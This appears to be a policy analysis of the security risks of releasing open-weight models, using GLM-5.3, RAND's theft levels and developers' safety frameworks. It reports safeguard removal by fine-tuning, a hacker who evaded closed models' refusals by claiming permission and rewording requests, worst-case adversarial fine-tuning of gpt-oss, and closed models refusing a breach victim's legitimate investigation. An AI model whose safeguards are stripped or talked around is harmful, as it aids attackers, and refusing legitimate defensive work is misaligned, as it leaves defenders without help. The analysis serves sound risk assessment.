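The operational capacity levels sort attackers by what they could steal. Nobody needs to steal weights that a company has published, and some researchers conclude that an open-weight release gives the model to attackers of every tier at once. Their argument has four steps:

1. People can copy published weights without limit, and the developer cannot recall them.
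2. Some of the people who download the weights can remove the safeguards in them.
3. Those people can publish the altered copy for others to download.
4. Anyone who has the altered copy can use it.

Tse and colleagues make this argument in their framework for open-weight models. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops GLM-5.3. The framework distinguishes four types of user. Ordinary users rely on ready-made software and do not alter the weights. Skilled developers have a single server and public tools for altering models. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build other software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to the model developer's.

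These types are based on what people can do with a model, while RAND's levels are based on what they can do to a target, so someone can rank high on one and low on the other. For example, a microbiologist with 20 years of laboratory experience who has never altered a model is an ordinary user, while a student who retrains models as a hobby is a skilled developer, even though he may be no threat to anyone.

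Tse and colleagues think the interaction between attacker types matters more than any single type. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download. A single release therefore "exposes a model to every tier at once", and the developer cannot choose who uses it.

### Copying, altering and sharing

The claim about copying is the best supported. In early September 2026, less than two weeks after the weights were released, the model card for Z.ai's latest large model, *GLM-5.3*, showed a monthly download count of 410,074. That count may include many downloads of the same model by one company's servers. But if only one download in ten left a lasting copy, and 99 per cent of the owners deleted theirs on request, about 410 copies would remain, and anyone with access to one could duplicate it.

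Safeguards in the weights are also weak. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. GLM-5.3 has more than ten times as many parameters, so the same work would probably cost more. It might also change the model's behavior more, since Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between what a model will do with and without its safeguards widens as models grow.

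People have shared thousands of text models with disabled safeguards. Hobbyists who dislike refusals have good reason to publish such models, but a criminal group or intelligence service that has trained a model to be better at attacks has good reason to keep it private or sell it. The lower tiers can therefore expect to get the released model without its refusals, but probably not the improvements that the best-equipped attackers make for themselves.

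### What filtering the training data changes

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data weakens the second step of the argument, since removing the safeguards then reveals less. Tse and colleagues report that in recent studies, models trained on filtered data were far harder to retrain for harmful uses than models whose safeguards were added after training, and filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated tasks.

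They also describe two limits. First, a user can supply the missing information in a prompt, and the model can then use it. Second, researchers do not yet know which training material produces which abilities, so a developer cannot be sure what to leave out.

The first limit, filtering, may hinder novices more than experts. An expert may know which documents a filtered model lacks and where to find them, but a novice often cannot tell what is missing. Filtering may therefore restore some of the difference between tiers that a release removes. A skilled team could train the model on the missing material and publish the result, but it would first have to collect that material, which is harder than removing refusals.

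Filtering training data is less promising against computer attacks. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to later training. Z.ai reports that the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the release, explains that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that its ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended. Deleting documents about hacking from the original training data would probably not have prevented that growth. Programmers also want a model that finds flaws, so an AI developer would be reluctant to remove the skill.

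### Running a very large model

An attacker who has downloaded a model still needs hardware that can run it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up 753 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, and running the model takes additional memory. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes, or 141 per chip. It could hold GLM-5.3 comfortably, but could barely fit a model with a trillion parameters.

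At roughly assumed prices of $30,000 to buy a chip or $3 an hour to rent one, the server's eight chips would cost $240,000 to buy, while the whole server would rent for $24 an hour. An attacker could rent it for a 40-hour week for $960, just within RAND's $1,000 budget for an OC1 operation. Renting it continuously for a month would cost about $17,500, which is too much for OC2 but a small expense for OC3. Renting therefore removes most of the financial barrier, though the attacker must still be able to set up the server.

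Compressed copies need less memory, but Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes and still calls the hardware barrier brutal. That is about 2.3 bits per parameter, and compression this heavy usually reduces accuracy.

People can also pay to use a copy that someone else runs. Featherless' *GLM 5.3* (2026) lists a hosted copy at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, the same prices Z.ai charges. At those rates, $1,000 buys 400 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens, or about 375 million words in total. The model can handle up to a million tokens at a time, but the hosted copy handles only about 32,000, which makes it less useful for searching a large program for flaws.

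An attacker who uses a hosted copy has to go through the host, which can watch for misuse and close accounts. The copy may also still have its original refusals. But the developer has little say over who becomes a host. GLM-5.3's licence is close to the very permissive MIT licence, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, with one added clause that applies above $10 billion in revenue. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* explains that hosting companies above a revenue threshold need a security review by Z.ai. Smaller hosts don't need one, though they may well have fewer staff to look for misuse.

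### From a running model to a successful attack

Altering a model takes more memory and skill than running it. A skilled developer with one server might be able to alter a small model but not GLM-5.3. In early September the model card listed 37 compressed versions and only three that people had trained further. The count covers a short period and includes only versions that people published and linked to the original, so it may miss the most dangerous ones. But the third step of the argument holds if even one team succeeds and shares its work.

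A model without safeguards can also fail at the task. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that it scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Nobody had independently verified these results. In July, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3, another large open model. It did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

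A model that is better at finding software flaws than exploiting them helps experienced hackers more than amateurs, because an experienced hacker can build the attack without the model's help. A biological attack also requires materials, a laboratory and practical skill, which downloading a model does not provide.

The table applies these steps to a model the size of GLM-5.3. The entries are estimates that assume someone has published a copy without safeguards.

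| User type | Download the weights | Run the model | Remove the safeguards | Succeed in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Yes | Mostly through a host | No, but can download an altered copy | Only if the model does most of the work or the user has other relevant skills |
| Skilled developers | Yes | Yes, on a rented server | Possibly | Depends on their skill in the field of the attack |
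| Professional teams | Yes | Yes | Yes | More likely in computing than in biology, unless they also have laboratory skills |
| Well-resourced actors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, but some could succeed without the model |

Every type of user can therefore get the weights, and nearly every type can run them for a modest price. But ordinary users who want a private copy without safeguards depend on other people's work, and many attackers of every type will fail at the last step. Tse and colleagues also say that, for the largest models, the risk from lower barriers is concentrated among well-resourced actors, which is hard to reconcile with their claim about every tier. Because people can rent servers or use hosted copies, the group that might misuse these models is probably larger than that, though still much smaller than the number of people who download them.

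### Misuse of closed models

Closed models do not keep out every attacker either. Tse and colleagues note that customers can override a closed model's safeguards by using services that let them retrain it, and that criminals and others have misused closed models through their ordinary interfaces. Toh and Jain reply that a company can at least detect such an attack on its own service and cut off the attacker.

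The marginal risk of a release excludes the misuse that would happen anyway. If 1,000 people want to misuse a model, a closed service might stop 900 of them from getting useful help. After an open release, all 1,000 could download the weights, but perhaps only 300 could run a copy without safeguards. In this made-up case, the release adds 200 people to the 100 who would have got help anyway. Those 200 would also tend to be less skilled or less persistent than the first 100, so a smaller share of them might succeed.

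### Defenders receive the model too

Defenders can download the model on the same day as attackers. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Those safeguards failed to distinguish a victim from an attacker, but Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission because its weights were open.

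However, defenders fail at the same steps as attackers. A small clinic can download GLM-5.3 but probably has nobody to run it, while Hugging Face had the staff to use GLM-5.2 immediately. Tse and colleagues say that the net effect depends on whether defenders can adapt faster than open models improve and attackers get hold of them. Defenders are likely to do better in software, where a supplier can send one fix to every customer, than in biology, where a new vaccine can take months or years.

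Openness also has benefits that do not depend on security. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, quoted in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026), says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent power from concentrating in a few hands. The article also describes a report in which Anthropic calls GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk, largely because people can download and modify it. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Z.ai profits from the reputation of its open models, so neither company is a neutral judge.

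### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. It promised to publish them in about two weeks. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told reporters that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. The weights appeared on 25 August according to noze, or on 28 August according to Cornelißen. Featherless dates its hosted copy to 25 August, which supports the earlier date.

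Z.ai also said it would keep the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users. It can enforce this on its own service, but not on a downloaded copy with the same abilities. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modify the model once the weights were public. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable cybersecurity models and have set no date for lifting that requirement.

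The staging therefore delayed access to the weights by about two weeks but did not change who could eventually have them. A delay can still reduce harm if defenders use it, because an attacker with GLM-5.3 can no longer exploit a flaw once maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix. Z.ai published a record of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects when it announced the model, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and it offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. But two weeks is very little time to fix thousands of flaws, and many organisations install updates late.

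Staging a release can change who ends up with the model if the developer is willing to stop the release partway. Tse and colleagues recommend suspending a release when a model crosses a "red line", their term for an unacceptable outcome. A developer that finds such a problem while only its partners have the model can still keep the weights private.

### Whether the threshold should be lower

Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because a closed model's safeguards reduce some of the risk, while an open model's safeguards may not last. They leave the size of the difference to an overall judgement of who can use the model and in what setting, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm.

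Whether open release needs a lower threshold depends on whether the developer tests the model with its safeguards on. Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability with safeguards and 70 without them, and the developer refuses to release anything above 50. If the developer tests it with safeguards on, the model passes but can reach 70 once users remove them, so open release needs a lower threshold. If the developer removes the safeguards before testing, the model scores 70 and fails at the existing threshold. Tse and colleagues recommend both a lower threshold and testing for the worst that a well-resourced user could get out of the weights. A developer that does both may count the loss of safeguards twice and hold back models that are safe enough to publish.

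A developer that tests a model without safeguards still has reason to leave some safety margin. Later tools may make the model more capable, and the best-equipped attackers may have more time or resources than the testers. The right margin depends on how quickly tools improve and how far the testers fall short of those attackers, and neither has much to do with how many tiers receive the model.

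## What theft levels can and cannot say about release

RAND's study of model theft leaves out published models, because guarding one copy of a model is pointless when anyone can download it. Its levels for attackers (OC1 to OC5) and for security (SL1 to SL5) therefore apply only while a model is closed. They can still inform the decision to publish it, because they indicate which attackers the company's security keeps away from the weights.

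### Whom a release newly empowers

Releasing a model's weights gives new capabilities to attackers who can use the weights, could not have stolen them, and have no equally good alternative. Alternatives include other open models and the developer's own closed service, if an attacker can get past its safeguards.

Suppose 400 attackers could use a model's weights. Thirty of them could steal the weights, 250 have an alternative that serves them just as well, and 20 belong to both groups. The two groups contain 30 + 250 − 20 = 260 attackers when those 20 are counted only once, so releasing the weights newly empowers the other 140.

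The next table ignores alternatives and shows only what RAND's levels contribute. It assumes that a company's security stops every operation up to the matching level and none above it.

| Attacker's level | Closed model held at SL1 | Closed model held at SL3 | Closed model held at SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Release adds this tier | Release adds this tier | Release adds this tier |
| OC2 | Could already steal it | Release adds this tier | Release adds this tier |
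| OC3 | Could already steal it | Release adds this tier | Release adds this tier |
| OC4 | Could already steal it | Could already steal it | Release adds this tier |
| OC5 | Could already steal it | Could already steal it | Release adds this tier |

Publishing a model held at SL3 therefore adds attackers in tiers OC1 to OC3 to those who can get the weights, and publishing one held at SL5 adds all five tiers. The SL5 case is hypothetical unless a company has reached that level, which RAND's researchers thought was impossible in 2024.

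Security is less clear-cut in practice than in the table, and an attacker who could steal a model may never try. If 50 criminal groups operate at OC3 and a company protects its model at SL2, all 50 count as able to steal it. But if only four try, each with a 50% chance of success, the expected number of thefts is two. Publishing the model would then give about 48 more groups access to it, although the table implies no increase.

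Stolen weights can also spread much further if the thief sells or publishes them. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Such a leak has the same effect on attackers as a release.

### Does poor security justify release?

Oddly, the table implies that a release gives fewer new attackers access to a model when the company's security is worse. A careless company can therefore argue that publishing its model would do little harm.

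A hypothetical case shows the flaw in that argument. Attackers with access to a certain model would do $100 million of harm a year: $10 million at OC1, $20 million at OC2, $40 million at OC3, $20 million at OC4 and $10 million at OC5. If everyone who can steal the model does so, theft from a company at SL1 already leads to $90 million of harm a year, and publishing adds only $10 million. At SL3, theft leads to $30 million and publishing adds $70 million. If openness brings benefits worth $25 million a year, release looks worthwhile at SL1 but not at SL3.

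However, the company at SL1 can also improve its security. Release looked nearly harmless only because the company's current security already allows $90 million of harm to the public each year. Publishing the weights would raise that harm to $100 million but bring $25 million of benefits, for a net cost of $75 million. Moving to SL3 would reduce the harm to $30 million, so it is better than publishing or doing nothing as long as the extra security costs less than $45 million a year.

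A company that cannot afford better security has a stronger case for release, because release would give defenders the same access to the weights as thieves. But it could also delete the weights or give them to a company that can protect them. If someone has already published a stolen copy, an official release adds very little.

Judging a release against a company's actual security would also reward negligence. A fairer baseline is the security a model of that capability ought to have. The IAEA's advice to ignore a plant's present defences when choosing which adversaries to plan for rests on a similar principle.

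### Breaking into a company and misusing a model

The main objection to using RAND's levels for release decisions is that they grade the ability to break into a company, not the ability to misuse a model. A skilled biologist with no hacking experience belongs at OC1, although she may be one of the few people who could act on a model's advice about a dangerous microbe. A ransomware gang at OC3 may have no one who has worked in a laboratory.

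The table below applies both tests to a model that could help with a biological attack and whose developer secures it at SL2. It leaves out alternatives and assumes the model cannot make up for a complete lack of laboratory skill.

| Attacker | Could steal the model? | Could misuse it in biology? | Newly empowered by release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with no relevant skill (OC1) | No | No | No |
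| Skilled biologist (OC1) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ransomware gang (OC3) | Yes | No | No |
| State with a weapons laboratory (OC4 or OC5) | Yes | Yes | No |

The amateur and the biologist share a theft level, so an analyst who relied on that level alone would count either both or neither as newly empowered. For biology, a theft level can show whether a release changes an attacker's access to the model, but the analyst needs a separate grade to judge whether that access would make any difference.

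The levels are more useful for cyberattacks, because stealing a model and misusing it take similar skills. A gang that can break into an AI company can probably break into a hospital without the model's help. Leaving that gang out of the count therefore excludes an attacker with less to gain. The count still includes weaker attackers who could not carry out such attacks before, though some of them would still fail with the model.

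### Google's inference from OC3

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which links dangerous capabilities to recommended levels of security, applies this distinction between thieves and misusers. One threshold covers models that help "low to medium resourced actors" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google says these actors would probably gain the most from that help but are unlikely to be a substantial theft threat at the level of RAND's OC3 groups.

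Google infers that such a model needs only moderate protection, which it calls "Security Level 2+". This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The previous version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), made the same statement about OC3 but recommended plain SL2.

That statement did not change, so it cannot be the reason for the extra measures. The measures are still sensible. RAND's OC3 tier covers insiders and well-funded criminals, and a thief who knows no biology could still pass the weights to someone who does.

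Google's premise is that the people who would gain most from a model are unable to steal it. If so, even moderate security keeps the model from them, and publishing the weights would remove that protection. The premise therefore justifies spending less on security, but it is also a reason not to publish the weights, unless those people already have an equally good alternative. The premise is a judgement about who gains most, and trials that measure uplift could show that it is wrong.

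Google can accept weaker security if it decides that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks, or if public models with weaker protection are about as capable. The second exception is reasonable for one company, but it has the same weakness as the argument from poor security. If several companies each cite the others' weak protection, all of them can lower their own.

Google also recommends Security Level 2+ for models that greatly help with cyberattacks, although it accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal them. It argues that automated defences and other adaptations could limit the damage, and that stronger security would slow innovation. Google bases the recommendation on this trade-off and does not claim that thieves would be too weak to succeed.

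### Alternatives and marginal risk

The remaining part of the calculation is to remove attackers who have an equally good alternative. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues' 2024 framework for marginal risk provides a way to do this. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
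4. Gather evidence of the marginal risk that open models add.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Counting newly empowered attackers covers the first two steps and part of the fourth. It leaves out defences, so it can overstate the danger. If a release lets 1,000 more people write convincing fraudulent emails, but mail filters would stop nearly all of those emails, the release adds little harm.

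Low-skilled hackers may be able to use a closed model instead of open weights. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a hacker with questionable skills who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the targets. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and he got past each refusal by rewording the request.

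Publishing a model of similar ability would not have given this hacker any new capability. Uren argues that by June 2026 the hacker could have done the same work with an open model on his own machine. But this is a single case, and it came to light because the hacker was careless. The two companies could also still have closed his accounts.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Whether an alternative is equally good depends largely on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, compared the two for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. On average, the best open model matched the best closed model of four months earlier.

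Epoch AI counted a match when the older closed model was not significantly better. The lag was six months under a stricter rule that required the open model to have the higher estimated score. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the index cannot include closed models that companies keep to themselves.

Other estimates of general ability are similar. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Mozilla, a nonprofit that develops the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of task that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

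*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that leading open models are four to seven months behind closed models at cyberattacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older, though AISI had fewer of these tests and treats them as weaker evidence. Open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months.

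A newer analysis suggests the gap has not closed further. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch AI's cyber index and ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Barry's method differs from AISI's, so the two figures do not show that the gap has widened.

The lag also depends on the task. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall in British and American government tests, while leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent. Open models have come much closer in other tests. The Russian news report *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* (the-geek.ru) says the testing company Vals found that an open DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of tasks on simulated company networks, compared with 81 per cent for OpenAI's most advanced cyber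 model, which only trusted partners can use.

Attackers with little equipment trail further behind, because the best open models need many chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. An attacker can narrow this gap by renting a server or using a hosted copy.

Open models are also cheaper to run, which lets an attacker with little money try more often. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. OC1's $1,000 budget would pay for 11, 21 or 840 attempts. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the other two, so the extra attempts make up for only part of the difference.

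### What a few months buy against each tier

The time a developer gains by withholding a model depends on how soon another developer releases an open equivalent. If a leading closed developer withholds its model, attackers who rely on open models will probably wait four to seven months for a comparable one. If a company's open model is only two months ahead of the next open one, withholding it gains two months, however far ahead the closed models are.

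Attackers at OC1 and OC2 face most of this delay, because they cannot steal a reasonably well-protected model. They can still misuse closed services, as the hacker in Uren's account did. AISI describes the delay as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have similar ones without safeguards.

A recent test gives an idea of what defenders need to prepare for. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a well-protected simulated network in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so an OC1 budget would cover about five runs.

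AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for this test, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore does not show that amateurs could now break into any company for $168. But if open models reach the level of GPT-6 Astra six or seven months after its release in September 2026, people at OC1 could download a model with that ability in March or April 2027. The date is uncertain because AISI warns that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

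For OC3 attackers, the value of the lag depends on the developer's security. A company at SL3 can probably delay them as long as it delays amateurs. A company at SL2 probably cannot stop them, but an OC3 operation takes several months, and by then an open model may be nearly as good as the stolen one. Many gangs may therefore prefer to wait for the open model. They also lose less by waiting than amateurs do, because expert hackers can already use weaker open models to speed up their work.

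A lag gives little protection against OC4 and OC5. SL3 is not enough to stop the leading cyber states, which may also have capable models of their own. A state with a smaller hacking programme has to choose its targets, so it may use its few strong operations elsewhere and wait for an open model.

A delay of a few months helps less in biology, where defences take longer to develop. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so its figures do not show how long a developer could delay a biological attacker by keeping a model closed.

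An open-weight model with strong cyber capabilities can also make other companies' closed models easier to steal. If the model lets an OC2 attacker carry out operations that used to require an OC3 team, a company at SL2 can no longer count on keeping that attacker out.

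## The attackers named in developers' policies and release tests

RAND's levels describe people who might steal a model, but a developer deciding whether to release one also has to describe the people who might misuse it. Some developers do this in their frontier safety policies, the published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or limits on release. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the twelve policies he found as of 21 April 2026. He covered misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

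Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker for either kind. The table paraphrases the eight fullest sets of descriptions.

| Developer | Attackers seeking weapons | Cyber attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, such as one with an undergraduate's knowledge of cyberattacks |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; teams with expert backing | None |
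| G42 | Someone with only introductory experience of biology | A "determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Five descriptions that combine skill, group size and resources | None, but the working time of human experts serves as a yardstick |
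| Microsoft | People with a scientific or technical education; experts with PhDs | Attackers from low-skilled to expert, some of them well resourced |
| OpenAI | Novices, experts, non-state actors and terrorists | "Unilateral actors" and professional hackers |

Amazon and Microsoft grade attackers mainly by education and skill, Google by resources, and G42 partly by determination, so nobody can compare the policies to see which developer assumes the stronger attacker. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of cyber risk but described no cyber attacker. Several of these developers also promise realistic tests. Meta, for example, promises to consider an attacker's money, computing power and access to laboratories. But as Zhang points out, a test can be realistic only for a particular attacker, so an outsider cannot check the promise without knowing which attacker the developer assumed.

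Some of the texts have since changed. Google has a newer version than the one in the survey, but it keeps the wording about low to medium resources. Anthropic has revised its policy more than once. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework to rate a new model.

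### Novices, students and grades of skill

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, uses the same definition. A model reaches the middle of three tiers for weapons if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological or chemical threats.

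The definition leaves out time, money, accomplices and access to a laboratory. It also doesn't define "basic" or "relevant". A first-year chemistry student and a hospital technician with ten years of laboratory experience might both count as novices, but the technician has much of the practical skill the student lacks. A trial that recruited only such students could get very different results from one that recruited only such technicians.

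OpenAI does specify the baseline, which is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore measures uplift over a 2021 internet search rather than marginal risk, and counts help that today's open models already give. But the fixed date stops developers from making a series of small increases look harmless by comparing each model with the one before.

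Magic, which develops AI coding tools, wrote the most specific description of an attacker in the survey. In its July 2024 policy, Magic asks whether a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate would have a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure after spending three months and $1 million on computing. At the rental price of $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $1 million would rent about 150 chips for three months.

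Even so, Magic doesn't specify how likely a substantial chance is, whether the student has help, or what counts as breaking infrastructure. The combination of attributes is also odd, because the skill and number of attackers belong near the bottom of RAND's scale, while the time and money belong at OC3. Few students have $1 million, and one who did could hire professionals. Magic may have meant the budget as a safety margin, but nuclear planners insist on believable combinations of attributes and would probably reject this one.

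Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026 classifies attackers by both skill and resources. It distinguishes small cells of low or moderate skill, high-skilled actors, and well-resourced groups of high-skilled actors. Its predecessor used skill alone. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, lists three of the older thresholds: known medium-impact weapons for people of low and moderate skill, known high-impact biological weapons for the highly skilled, and new high-impact biological weapons for the highly skilled.

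The newer wording is an improvement, because five skilled people pose a different problem if they have a laboratory. But the grades in Zhang's survey have no defined boundaries. He asks what separates medium skill from low skill and what "well resourced" means. Two evaluators could apply Meta's words to the same group and disagree.

### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and attackers who are individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and in the version that Zhang surveyed, the attackers were "moderately resourced expert-backed teams".

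Anthropic's novice is defined a little more clearly than OpenAI's because evaluators can recruit people with the specified degree. The team described in CB-2 is less clearly defined. "Moderately resourced" has no figure attached, and "expert-backed" could describe a group led by an experienced weapons scientist or one that gets occasional advice from a professor.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy instead named "moderately resourced state programs." In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help such programs develop weapons. Zhang reports that in February 2026 the company acknowledged it could not confidently rule out such help from Claude Opus 4.6, even after extensive tests. It warned that its existing methods might soon be unable to give a clear answer.

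This was not a finding that the model had helped or would help a weapons programme. Experts who tested Opus 4.6 tended to think it made researchers more productive but produced no truly novel ideas. The danger therefore depends on the attacker, since a programme with good scientists but too few of them might gain a lot from such a model, and one short of ideas would gain little. Evaluators also cannot recruit the staff of a real weapons programme, so they have to guess how well results from ordinary scientists would apply to them.

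Anthropic then changed the wording of CB-2. In version 3.3 of the policy, the test is whether a model could functionally replace world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

The two wordings could still give different answers. A model might halve the time an expert-backed team needs without being able to replace the team's best scientist. An evaluator might well decide that this model had crossed the older threshold, but it clearly would not have crossed the newer one. The new wording is easier to test, since evaluators can compare a model's work with a specialist's. But it no longer describes the people who receive the expertise, only the expertise the model supplies. Anthropic's *Responsible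 Scaling Policy* (2026) has since reached version 3.4, in force from 8 July.

After an inconclusive test, a developer that keeps its weights private can release the model and continue monitoring it, but a developer that publishes the weights has to decide whether to release them before the uncertainty is resolved.

### Turning a description into a test

To test a model fully against the student Magic describes, evaluators would have to recruit talented undergraduates, give each of them three months and $1 million of computing, and let them alter the model as they liked. Ten students would need up to $10 million of computing, and the evaluators would also have to build a realistic imitation of a power grid for them to attack. Few developers will pay for that, so most shorten the test and use substitutes for the attacker. Each substitution makes the result less reliable, and readers can't judge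 by how much unless they know which attacker the test was meant to represent.

Zhang links an attacker's attributes to choices in test design. For a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, he recommends using participants with real expertise, not second-year students, and testing planning more than factual knowledge, because the researcher already knows the facts. Evaluators should decide which changes to the model to permit based on the attacker's skill with AI, since a beginner might only reword requests, while an expert could retrain the model and build other software around it. If the attacker is a team, the test needs several people and several sessions. Participants also need time to get used to the equipment, or their confusion will distort the results.

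Evaluators can get very different results from the same model by changing the number of attempts. If a model has a 2 per cent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 87 per cent chance in 100. Five attempts might be right for an attacker who expects to be detected, and 100 for one who can practise on a private copy. Evaluators should therefore base the number on the attacker's patience, money and need for secrecy, but few policies describe these in enough detail.

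### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest published case for an open release. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers altered the larger of the two models as a capable attacker might. They made versions that no longer refused dangerous requests and were as strong as possible in biology or cyberattacks.

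The researchers assumed an attacker who is skilled at machine learning, can gather specialised data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can retrain gpt-oss extensively but lacks the expertise and computing power to build such a model from scratch. By budget alone, the attacker is above RAND's OC3 and within OC4. The assumption reasonably leaves out states and companies that can build their own models, since they need gpt-oss least. The attacker simulated in the tests was stronger than this description in one respect, because the researchers used OpenAI's own best training methods.

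Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who gets past a closed model's safeguards.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
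| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from all three |
| Troubleshooting experts' unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |

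The altered model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols. It gained very little in cybersecurity, where it scored below o3 on every test. On simulated networks, all the models failed completely unless the researchers gave them hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches, problems that had little to do with security.

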